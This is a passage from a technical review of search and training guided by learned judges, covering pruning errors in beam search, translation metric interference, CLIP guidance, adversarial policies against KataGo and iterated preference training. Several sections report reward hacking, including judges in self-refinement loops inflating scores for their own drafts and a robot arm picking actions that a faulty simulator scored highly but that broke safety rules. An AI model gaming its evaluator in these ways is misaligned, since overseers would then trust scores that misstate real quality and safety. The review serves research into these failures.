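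Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a related limit by assuming that exactly one candidate is correct, however large the pool. If Δ is that candidate's advantage in true quality and σ is the noise in the judge's scores, the largest useful pool is 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)). That gives about 16 candidates when Δ is 2.33 times σ, but fewer than three when the two are equal. Beyond roughly this size, the best wrong candidate can be expected to outscore the correct one. The judge still does better than chance, since a random pick from a pool of n would be right only one time in n. The formula is more useful for showing how sharply the value of a wide search depends on the judge's accuracy than for setting an exact width.

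Read literally, Joo and Klabjan's definition of viability covers almost any partial solution, because the generator could always write that the last step was wrong and start again. So the theorem fits generators that rarely retract a step much better than it fits those that often do.

### What happens as solutions get longer

The paper's abstract claims that non-viable partial solutions become more likely to receive spuriously high scores as reasoning gets deeper. This seems to conflict with the paper's assumption that the judge's noise and the limit on its bias both shrink or stay the same from one step to the next. If the noise shrinks and the gap in quality stays the same, any single pruning becomes safer.

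In their corollary about depth, Joo and Klabjan multiply the chances of surviving each pruning along the whole path, so the overall risk of losing every viable candidate grows with each extra step, even if later steps are safer. Suppose the risk of losing the last viable candidate is 10% at the first pruning and drops by one percentage point each time, reaching 1% at the tenth. A correct path then survives all ten prunings only 57% of the time.

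Cinquin and Kristiadi's team measured how well a process reward model's scores predicted whether the final answer would be correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. This suggests that scores are least reliable early on, when they decide which branches the rest of the search will explore.

A wider beam offers some protection. If the system keeps eight partial solutions, it loses the correct answer only when at least eight non-viable candidates outrank every viable one. If the judge's errors were independent, this would be much rarer than a single bad ranking. But a judge that overrates one mistaken approach is likely to overrate several versions of it, and these can fill the beam.

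### Keeping partial solutions that differ

Joo and Klabjan's proposed remedy, maximin search, addresses these shared errors. It chooses the set of partial solutions with the highest value of

total score − B × √(sum of similarities)

The sum includes every ordered pair in the set, including each solution paired with itself. The method calculates similarity, which ranges from 0 to 1, from the judge's internal representations of the partial solutions. The square root is about 2 for two near-identical solutions and 1.41 for two unrelated ones. B sets the possible size of the judge's errors. If those errors vary smoothly, so that similar solutions get similar errors, the penalty equals the largest total error the set could contain, and maximin search therefore maximises the set's worst-case value.

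In the coat problem, the two steps that beam search kept both take 20% of the wrong price. If they count as identical and B is 0.2, their combined value is 0.83 + 0.78 − 0.40 = 1.21. Replacing the second with the correct equation, 0.8p = 60, gives 0.83 + 0.71 − 0.28 = 1.26, so maximin search keeps an equation that leads to the correct answer, $75. The judge's scores haven't changed, so both wrong steps still score higher than the correct one.

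Joo and Klabjan tested the method with two small generators, a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, four sets of mathematics problems and budgets of 16 and 64 solutions. It was best in 10 of the 16 settings and tied for best in four. They report average relative gains of 17–35% over ordinary beam search with the same judge. The relative gains are smaller when calculated for each problem set from their results table and averaged over the four sets, ranging from about 3% to 28% depending on the generator and budget.

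Most of the relative gain comes from two sets of 30 competition problems each, on which the models did badly. In one setting accuracy nearly doubled, from 8.9% to 16.7%, or a little over two more problems solved. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the gains were between 0.6 and 4.4 percentage points. These gains are still useful for a method that needs no training and adds under 1% to the running time.

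### Guided search against repeated sampling

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that pruning discards correct paths. The study compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the generator writes many complete solutions independently. The generators were two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. One kind of judge estimated the chance that a partial solution would end in the right answer, and the other was a process reward model. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the harder MATH collection.

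Yu and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. A user who receives a single answer won't get the full benefit of high coverage, because something still has to pick a correct solution from the batch. But coverage is the right measure to check whether pruning has removed every correct solution, because it doesn't depend on that final choice.

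With one finished solution per problem, guided search clearly beat repeated sampling. On GSM8K, the process reward model raised coverage by more than 20 percentage points. The lead shrank as the number of solutions grew, and in the cases the paper describes, repeated sampling overtook guided search between 4 and 16 solutions. By 32 solutions, guided search was behind by about 5 to 10 points on GSM8K and 20 to 30 on MATH, depending on the judge. The comparison favored guided search, which used more computation for the same number of finished solutions because it generated eight candidate steps for every partial solution it kept.

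The reversal was generally larger on harder problems, where guidance ought to help most. With DeepSeekMath and the judge that predicted final outcomes, guided search at 32 solutions was 3.1 points behind on the easiest level of MATH and 23.9 behind on the hardest. When the training data left out the hardest level, the deficit on that level grew to 32.8 points.

Yu and colleagues then looked for the cause by having the generator finish each candidate branch several times, which ordinary guided search never does. They used 4 attempts on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and called a branch valid if any attempt reached the right answer. In between 77% and 89% of the failed searches, the judge had discarded all the valid branches at some step. In the rest, the generator had failed to produce a valid branch. The judge was therefore the main obstacle by a wide margin, although this analysis covers only the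 outcome-predicting judge. The validity label is also approximate, since 16 attempts can miss a branch that rarely succeeds and faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right number.

Cinquin and colleagues found that steering generation with beam search or Monte Carlo tree search gave final accuracy not significantly different from best-of-8, where the judge only chooses among eight finished solutions. They tested the methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using one generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the process reward model made for it. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, the two forms of beam search about 72%, and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. Greedy best-first search, which always extends whichever partial solution currently has the highest score, reached only 46%. At least one of eight independent solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the judge sometimes missed correct answers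 that the generator had written.

Tree search thus used more compute than best-of-8 without measurably improving on it, though neither beam search nor Monte Carlo tree search clearly did harm. The relatively good result for Monte Carlo tree search makes sense because the method uses the judge's scores only for finished solutions, where they are most reliable.

Dalal and colleagues report clearer benefits, though their baseline was a single unguided attempt. On 5,975 questions in ten subjects, beam search with a process reward model improved three generators by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 percentage points at widths of up to four. When the same search used the generator's own confidence as the score, one generator stayed level and the other two lost 5.4 and 3.9 points at width four. Dalal and colleagues also examined 25 biology questions that a single attempt got right and the wide search got wrong,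 and found that the wrong solutions consistently had the higher scores.

These experiments support step-by-step steering over a single attempt when the judge is competent in the subject. They give little reason to prefer it to generating several complete solutions and using the judge once at the end. All of the experiments used generators with at most about 8 billion parameters, and stronger judges should make fewer pruning errors that rule out a correct answer.

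### Following the judge less strictly

Fadeeva and colleagues respond to these failures by keeping the judge involved at every step but removing the hard cut-off. Their method, verifier-guided self-consistency, estimates both the probability that the latest step is correct and the probability that the solution will eventually succeed from there. The second estimate matters because a correct step can still make no progress, for example by restating the question.

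The generator proposes a step, and the system accepts it with a probability equal to the product of the two estimates, raised to the power α. If it rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of the five at random, favouring those with higher estimates. The system builds five solutions independently this way and returns the most common answer. A misjudged step can spoil the solution it appears in, but it can't spread to the other four as it could if they shared a beam.

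With a 1.5-billion-parameter generator and α set to 10, the method averaged 63.1% across five sets of problems in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. The best version of beam search in the main comparison averaged 60.7%. Beam search steered only by the step-correctness scores averaged 46.0%, which was worse than the 47.9% from a single unguided attempt, even though it generated more than 30 times as much text.

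The judge's training explains much of that loss. On MATH, where its training data came from, beam search with step scores raised accuracy to 77.4%, from 70.6% for a single attempt. On science questions, accuracy fell from 56.0% to 44.8%, and on common-sense questions from 35.1% to 31.1%.

Further tests by Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that random acceptance accounts for only a small part of the 17-point difference between beam search (46.0%) and the new method (63.1%). Giving beam search both estimates raised its score to 53.6%, and adding a vote over its finished solutions raised it to 60.8%, leaving a gap of 2.3 points. That gap depends on α. The new method scored 59.5% with α at 1, and 63.1% was the best of four settings tried on the same problems.

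### Steering a robot's actions

A robot faces a similar problem, since each action affects the situation in which it chooses the next. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that turns camera images and an instruction into the movements of a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicted the result of each, and the arm carried out part of the best-scoring one before the next decision.

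The judge in this experiment was an accurate simulator with errors deliberately added, not a learned model, so the researchers could score every chosen action both with and without the errors. In one task, the arm had to put down a frying pan, and the errors were in the judge's estimates of object positions. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, the predicted reward of the chosen actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their reward in the accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The arm almost never completed the task safely, although its best success rate was 100% when the accurate simulator chose the actions.

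This was one of the worst cases, chosen to illustrate the problem. Across all 60 cases, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with a faulty simulator as the judge, compared with 49.8% with an accurate one. Steering with the faulty judge helped on average, but only about half as much as steering with the accurate one.

Adding candidates also led to more safety violations that the simulator missed. Khattar and colleagues tried a selection rule that considered only actions the faulty simulator predicted to be safe. When they applied it to saved decisions, the number of chosen actions that actually broke a safety rule rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The simulator had predicted that these actions were safe, so no filter based on its predictions could have caught them.

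### Blind spots that survive real game results

Game-playing programs offer a stronger test because the rules determine the correct result of every game. KataGo, a leading open-source program for the board game Go, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning from any position. These estimates guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which picks the moves when the program plays itself. KataGo then trains the network to suggest the moves the search favored and to predict who won. The learned judge therefore steers the games that produce its own training data, but the rules decide the winners it learns to predict.

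This arrangement has produced programs far stronger than any human, but it did not remove their blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, yet it lost to human amateurs. It won mainly by luring KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, because KataGo failed to detect when such a group was about to be captured.

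The attack still won 72% of games when KataGo searched further, examining 10 million positions per move. Human experts learned the attack and used it to beat several other top programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences:

- KataGo's developer had started some of the program's practice games from positions that contained the ring-shaped trap. The resulting networks resisted the original attack, but a newly trained attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even with a deep search.
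- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds of alternating training, in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo learned to defend against it. The last attacker still won 42% of games against a deep search. Another, trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% against a shallower one.
- They also trained a program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, to find out whether the original network design was responsible. It lost 78% of its games to an adapted version of the attack.

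The defences made attacks harder, and in the second case the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games once KataGo searched more deeply. But each defended program remained vulnerable to some version of the ring-shaped trap, which people can easily learn to avoid. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program that practises against an equally strong opponent with the same habits is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge.

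It took a hostile opponent to expose the Go programs' weakness, and these studies give no evidence that KataGo reaches the vulnerable positions in ordinary play. In guided text generation, by contrast, the search itself looks for whatever the judge scores highly. The Go results also show a limit of outside feedback that applies to both settings. The true result of a game can correct the judge's estimates for positions that occur in play, but it does little for positions that the judge's steering prevents from occurring.

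## What do outside measures show when one metric both chooses and scores?

Translation is one of the best places to measure the loop, because researchers routinely collect evidence that doesn't come from the steering judge. Professional translators rate the output, other people write reference translations to compare it with, and more than a dozen automatic metrics exist. But translation has no definitive check like the rules of Go or a program's unit tests, because a sentence can have many good translations and many subtly wrong ones.

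The older metrics measure overlap with a reference translation. BLEU counts shared word sequences, and chrF counts shared character sequences. BLEURT, COMET and MetricX are learned judges, neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Some of these newer metrics, called quality-estimation metrics, are reference-free judges that need only the source sentence and the translation.

### Two ways to choose a translation

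Quality-estimation reranking is best-of-N with a quality-estimation metric as the judge.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding makes it possible to choose with a metric that needs a reference. A new sentence has no reference translation, so the method uses the generator's own candidates as stand-ins. It returns the candidate h with the highest value of

average score of h = (1/N) × Σ u(h, y)

Here u(h, y) is the metric's score for h when y serves as the reference, and the sum runs over all N candidates. Suppose there are three candidates, and the metric scores the pair A and B at 0.8, A and C at 0.3, and B and C at 0.4. Leaving out each candidate's comparison with itself, the averages are 0.55 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.35 for C, so the system returns B.

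Comparing each of 1,000 candidates with the others takes about a million comparisons, while reranking takes 1,000 scores. The comparisons help to rule out a candidate that has nothing to do with the source sentence, since it will resemble few of the others and get a low average. But a mistake that most of the candidates share will raise the average of each candidate that contains it.

### What professional translators preferred

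*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) tested both methods on English-to-German news translation, with 1,000 candidates per sentence. The baseline was beam search, which uses no judge and looks for the translation to which the generator assigns the highest probability. Three professional translators rated the results from 0 to 6.

| How the system chose | COMET-QE 2020 | COMET-QE 2021 | BLEU | Human rating |
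|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no judge | 36.0 | 10.9 | 34.3 | 4.47 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE 2020 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 4.05 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE 2021 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 15.2 | 3.44 |
| Minimum Bayes risk with BLEURT | 43.4 | 10.8 | 25.4 | 4.67 |

Both versions of COMET-QE, a quality-estimation metric, scored their own choices highest, but the translators rated those choices below the baseline. Using one version to check the other would not have helped, because the 2020 version scored the 2021 version's choices at 43.5, well above the baseline's 36.0, although people rated them lowest. Some of the chosen translations contained serious errors or were unrelated to the source. Freitag and colleagues suspect that the candidate lists caused the problem, since a list of 1,000 random samples includes some very bad translations, and reranking has no safeguard if the metric happens to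 score one of them highly.

Choosing with BLEURT raised the human rating, but not with every generator. With a smaller translation model, minimum Bayes risk decoding raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5, while the human rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55. The BLEURT score rose even though the final evaluation compared the output with a human translation.

In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022) got a similar result on four test sets. They reranked translations with COMET-QE and evaluated them with COMET, a closely related metric that also uses a reference translation. COMET scores rose on all four sets while human ratings fell, though on one set the ratings fell by only 0.01 on a five-point scale. Experts who marked individual errors in the Russian translations found 80 critical errors after reranking, compared with 49 before.

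Steering by metrics can still work. The same study tried a reranker that combined several quality-estimation metrics with the generator's own probabilities, and it cut major and critical errors on the Russian test from 288 to 186.

### Why lower word overlap proves little

BLEU is not a reliable independent check on a learned judge, even though it has no learned preferences. It fell sharply for the reranked German translations that people disliked, but it also fell by 8.9 points for the translations selected with BLEURT, which people preferred to the baseline.

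A translation loses overlap whenever its wording differs from the reference, even if the difference isn't a mistake. One German sentence in Freitag and colleagues' study reports that an outbreak came "mit Ansage", literally "with announcement". Two human translators rendered this as "predictably" and "on cue", which share no words. Across the English–German test, a second human translation scored 31.5 on BLEU, lower than beam search at 34.3. But experts counted 0.39 weighted errors per sentence in the human translation and 2.03 in the beam search output.

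References can also be poor. For German to English, the human translation contained critical errors, and the experts ranked it below every machine translation in the comparison. A drop in BLEU or chrF shows that steering with the judge has moved the wording away from the reference, but someone has to read the translations to find out whether they got worse.

### Metrics that approve of each other's choices

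*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) used each of many metrics to choose among 128 translations by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, then scored the choices with all the other metrics. The table gives a few of the averages over 14 language pairs. The baseline is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

| How the system chose | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | BLEURT | chrF |
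|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no judge | 1.58 | 82.3 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| With MetricX | 0.656 | 85.5 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| With XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| With BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 82.3 | 53.2 |
| With chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

Each metric's best score went to the outputs selected with that metric. Selecting with MetricX more than halved the errors as measured by MetricX. Scores on XCOMET-XXL, another large neural metric, also clearly improved, while BLEURT fell slightly and chrF fell by almost seven points. A developer who selected with MetricX would have reported success or failure depending on whether they checked the results with XCOMET-XXL or chrF.

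Kovacs and colleagues had people mark the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Choosing translations with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, but choosing with several metrics at once did. In several single-metric cases, including MetricX on Chinese to English, people rated the chosen translations significantly worse than greedy decoding's, even though other neural metrics had rated them significantly better. Scoring with a different neural metric was therefore not enough to expose the problem.

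In one passage, a customer asks whether an order has been shipped, and the seller answers in Chinese that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation that reads naturally but incorrectly has the item out of stock. MetricX compares candidates with one another without using the source sentence, so it can't detect an invented detail if enough of the candidates contain something similar.

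These results are less favourable to minimum Bayes risk decoding than Freitag and colleagues' were. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this is because the generators have changed. Metrics used to improve translations largely by picking the more fluent ones, but Gemini's ordinary output was already fluent, so there was less to gain and the losses in accuracy mattered more. This explanation is still a hypothesis, since each translation had only one rater and the two studies also used different metrics and languages.

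### Metric interference

The general name for this problem is metric interference, which *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) defines as using the same or a related metric both to tune a system and to evaluate it. The paper studies metrics used to filter training data and metrics used to pick the final translation.

In the filtering experiment, copies of a small language model each trained on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. One copy got a random sample, and each of three others got the examples that a particular quality-estimation metric scored highest. Each of those metrics gave its highest score to the copy trained on its selections. But nearly all of the nine evaluation metrics, including BLEU, also scored the filtered copies above the random one on English-to-Chinese translation. Filtering probably helped, and interference mainly made it hard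 to tell which filter was best.

Interference was stronger when a metric picked the translations directly. In English-to-Chinese translation, choosing among 20 candidates with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 and lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. The disagreement came from about a third of the sentences, for which COMET rose while chrF fell. A separate comparison with human scores showed the same kind of distortion.

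Language models used as judges behaved the same way. When Prometheus 2, an open model trained for grading, chose Chinese-to-English translations, its own average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8. When InstructScore, a second judge, made the choices, its own score also improved and COMET also fell. Each judge rated the other's choices slightly better than greedy decoding. People did not rate these translations, so the experiment shows that each judge's scores favour its own selections, but it does not measure how much quality was lost.

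Pombal and colleagues' correction, MintAdjust, estimates what the steering metric would have said if it had not done the steering. It works in two steps:

1. A statistical model learns to predict COMET scores from the scores of other metrics, using translations that COMET did not help to choose.
2. For translations that COMET did choose, the method feeds the other metrics' scores into this model and reports its prediction in place of the real COMET score.

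Suppose translations with a certain mix of chrF, MetricX and other scores normally score 84 on COMET. If a translation with that mix was chosen using COMET and scores 88 on it, MintAdjust gives a score close to 84. The method needs no human ratings, but it assumes that steering outputs with COMET leaves the other metrics mostly undistorted.

The test used a 2024 translation competition in which an entry that chose its output with COMET came first on all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics but not by human judgment. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each method's comparisons of this entry with its rivals matched human judgments, with 1 as perfect agreement. MintAdjust scored 0.8278 and uncorrected COMET 0.8277. Against only the strongest rivals, they scored 0.685 and 0.678. The best of many variants reached 0.866, but it was chosen after the fact on the same data, so that figure is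 probably too high.

Switching to another single metric did not help either. MetricX scored 0.822 overall and 0.652 against the strongest rivals, no better than the metric that had chosen the outputs.

### Choosing with one metric and evaluating with others

In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid interference by keeping the metric they used for selection out of the evaluation. They used KIWI22, a small quality-estimation metric, to choose among up to 1,024 candidates, then scored the results with two word-overlap metrics and four neural metrics, all using human references. For English to Japanese, four bilingual annotators also rated 50 passages per model on a 100-point scale.

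The human ratings confirmed large gains. The average rating rose from 44.7 with one candidate to 67.4 with 1,024 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 69.4 to 74.6 for a 72-billion-parameter model. A 14-billion-parameter model with 1,024 candidates did about as well as the largest model with one. However, BLEU and chrF++, a variant of chrF, always ranked the smaller models below the larger ones.

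On English to Icelandic, which the generators handled badly, all the neural metrics rose steadily with the number of candidates, while the overlap scores dropped for every model except the largest. This time the overlap scores were right, because many of the chosen translations were partly in Chinese. For one sentence about prison oversight, KIWI22 gave 0.30 to a single garbled attempt at Icelandic and 0.80 to the best of 1,024 candidates, which was almost entirely in Chinese. The Chinese roughly conveys the meaning of the English, so KIWI22 seems to miss that the translation is in the wrong language. The four neural metrics had the same flaw even though they had access to an Icelandic reference, and two of them belong to the same family as KIWI22.

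### Images guided by CLIP

In some text-to-image systems, the judge also steers how each image is made. The model CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. CLIP guidance adjusts each step to raise CLIP's score. Unlike best-of-N, this steering can push the generator towards images it would almost never produce unaided.

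*GLIDE* (2021) compared CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance, which uses no outside judge. In classifier-free guidance, the generator makes one prediction with the caption and one without it, and the system exaggerates the difference. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more, but people preferred classifier-free guidance for both image quality and caption match. In Elo ratings, which are calculated from pairwise preferences, classifier-free guidance scored 82.7 for quality and 110.9 for caption match, while CLIP guidance scored −73.2 and 29.3. Under the usual Elo formula, these gaps mean that people would choose the classifier-free image about 71% of the time for quality and 62% for caption match.

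The second comparison is more damaging because CLIP is supposed to measure how well an image matches its caption. The paper's explanation is that guidance produces adversarial examples, images that CLIP scores higher than they deserve.

### When the judge comments on drafts

A judge that comments on drafts does more than choose between outputs; it also shapes what the generator writes next. Pan, He and colleagues studied this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), using 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. One copy of a language model graded an essay and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it, for five rounds. Human readers with a background in the humanities, three per essay, graded the essays by the same rubric without seeing the earlier drafts.

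With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the readers', and stayed high in the last round while the readers' scores fell. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the readers also saw improvement in the later drafts.

In the most informative comparison, a third copy of GPT-3.5 graded each draft without seeing the conversation that had produced it, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge in the loop and the human readers also stopped being statistically significant when the judge and the writer saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of one model share weaknesses and drift towards essays that exploit them. That can't be the whole explanation,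 because the third copy had the same weaknesses but did not inflate its scores in the same way. Much of the inflation seems to come from the shared conversation, perhaps because the judge can see that the writer has followed its advice. If so, using a fresh copy of the judge would remove much of the error in this setting, but it would not help with a translation metric, which has no memory of its earlier scores.

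*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) limited each step to the latest draft and its feedback, but the inflation still appeared. The procedure also made inflation likely by keeping a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, so the model's own score could only rise. As in best-of-N, drafts whose scores were too high by chance were more likely to be kept.

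The main task was translation, including from Yoruba to English, scored from −25 to 0. One rater checked 50 translations from each of three models before and after ten rounds of revision, and found no measurable improvement. The table shows how much each model's score for its own work exceeded the human score.

| Model | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
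| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The first column shows the judge's ordinary leniency, before it has steered anything. The difference between the columns is the leniency the loop added. In one example, GPT-4 had to translate a sentence about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. Its first attempt said that four healthy rats had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater gave it −11. Two rounds later, the wording was smoother but the meaning was still wrong. The human rater gave it −11 again, but GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

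Revision improved fluency and clarity, as measured by a separate automatic metric. On another task, which required a text to include about 30 given words, the share of texts that included all of them rose, but more slowly than the models estimated. Translations also improved when the feedback came from a program that had access to a correct translation and reported where the errors were. The models could therefore act on accurate criticism, but a system translating new text has no correct translation to check against.

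In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the judge could not see the material that the answers had to respect, and it played no part in the final scoring. For instruction following, a program checked 1,664 requirements, such as length or format, across 1,080 answers. The study therefore measures how the judge's advice affected quality, but not how much the judge would have overstated that quality. Unlike the other two studies, it also includes a comparison in which the generator received no feedback beyond an instruction to revise.

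| What the generator received | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first draft) | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Comments from a judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Comments from a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| The checker's own verdict | 90% | 81% | 91% |

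The uninformed comments made instruction following worse. They led the generator to fix 90 requirements and break 331, whereas it fixed 98 and broke 56 when it was only told to revise. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the generator broke the other 146 while changing something else. Over three rounds on a subset of the answers, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

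The other two columns should be read with more caution. On question answering, the uninformed comments lowered performance below its starting point, but barely more than the bare instruction did. On arithmetic, the comments' effect was within the margin of error. The bare instruction did by far the most harm there, probably because the generator has nothing new to check in a finished calculation and starts changing correct answers. Some of the damage in revision loops comes from repeated rewriting, regardless of which judge is used.

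The judge in the table was Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced it and could see the material, its comments improved all three results, by about 7, 16 and 6 percentage points. When it couldn't see the material, its comments lowered all three.

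## What happens when a judge's verdicts become training data, round after round?

Training on a judge's verdicts changes the generator, which then writes the outputs for the next round of judging. Over several rounds, the judge's slight preference for a wrong answer can make that answer the generator's usual one, while the average score the judge gives keeps rising.

### Training on a separate judge's preferences

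In its basic form, RLAIF uses a judge that stays fixed while the policy learns:

1. The policy writes two or more responses to each prompt.
2. A language model compares them and records which is better.
3. A reward model learns to predict these preferences. Some systems skip this step and use the language model's scores directly.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

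AI feedback isn't necessarily worse than human feedback. Harrison Lee and colleagues compared the two in 2023 and found that they worked about equally well, according to *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024).

If reinforcement learning pursued the score alone, it could push the policy towards whatever the judge rates highest, however strange. Step 4 therefore usually maximises

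average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, and β sets the price of moving. The policy that maximises this quantity has a simple form:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(score/β)

Guided decoding reweights tokens in much the same way, but there the generator stays as it was. Here the reweighted policy becomes the generator.

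Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same policy without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains directly on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))])

where π is the policy's probability for a response, π_ref is the reference policy's, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

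Iterated DPO repeats the process with new responses. The updated policy answers a set of prompts, the judge scores the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt form a new training pair.

### How a slight preference compounds

Suppose the judge stays fixed and each round uses the policy from the previous round as its reference. The first ideal update multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score/β). The second multiplies the result by the same factor again. After t rounds,

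probability after t rounds ∝ original probability × exp(t × score/β)

If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, t rounds are equivalent to a single round with β divided by t, so five rounds at β = 0.5 allow as much drift as one round at β = 0.1. If every round instead keeps the original policy as its reference, the ideal result is always the original probability times exp(score/β), so the tilt doesn't grow.

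For example, a question may have one right answer and one plausible wrong answer. The policy's initial odds of giving the right answer are 1 to 3. The judge scores the right answer 0.7 and the wrong one 0.9, and β is 0.2. Each round multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp((0.9 − 0.7)/0.2), or about 2.72.

| Rounds | Wrong answers, each round tied to the last policy | Judge's average score | Wrong answers, each round tied to the original policy |
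|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.750 | 25% |
| 1 | 48% | 0.795 | 48% |
| 2 | 71% | 0.842 | 48% |
| 3 | 87% | 0.874 | 48% |

With the moving reference, accuracy on this question falls from 75% to 13%, even though the judge's verdicts show an improvement after every round. A small error in the judge is enough to cause this. Under the standard model that links scores to preferences, a lead of 0.2 for the wrong answer means the judge picks it in only 55% of comparisons.

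The same arithmetic applies when the judge prefers the right answer. If the judge had scored the right answer 0.2 higher, three rounds would have taken that answer from 25% to 87%. Repeated training magnifies whatever preference the judge has on each question. If a policy starts out right half the time on every question and the judge prefers the right answer on 80% of questions, accuracy will climb towards 80%, but the policy will end up wrong almost every time on the other 20%.

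Real training departs from this ideal in both directions. DPO uses only which answer won each comparison, not by how much. If the judge always picks the same winner, the loss keeps falling as the odds in that answer's favor grow, and they stop growing only when training ends. Sampling has the opposite effect. Once 87% of answers are wrong, a batch of four contains no right answer 57% of the time, so the judge has nothing useful to compare. Training then slows with the error still in place, so scores that level off don't mean the policy has stopped making mistakes.

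### A model that grades its own training data

In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced, one model both writes responses and grades them. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. In each round, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. The model being trained wrote four responses to each prompt and graded every response three times on a scale of 0 to 5. The responses with the highest and lowest average grades formed a pair for DPO, which produced the model that served as both policy and judge in the next round.

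Over two such rounds, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. This benchmark uses a version of GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The model also became a slightly better judge, as its agreement with human rankings of pairs of responses rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, although it had received no further training in grading.

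The human rankings in that test covered responses written by people, so they can't show whether the judge had become better at spotting the mistakes that its own training had made more common.

The average length of responses more than doubled over the same two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this increase may explain part of the higher win rate. Scores fell by 1.7 to 4.4 points on four of five standard tests with answer keys and stayed level on the fifth.

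Human ratings confirmed the overall trend. The researchers themselves compared responses to 50 prompts, with three of them voting on each pair without knowing which model wrote which response. The later models had a larger advantage over a baseline trained only on the human-written examples. This is evidence that the responses became more appealing, though 50 prompts is a small sample and the raters, too, may have preferred longer answers.

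### Longer answers and more generous grades

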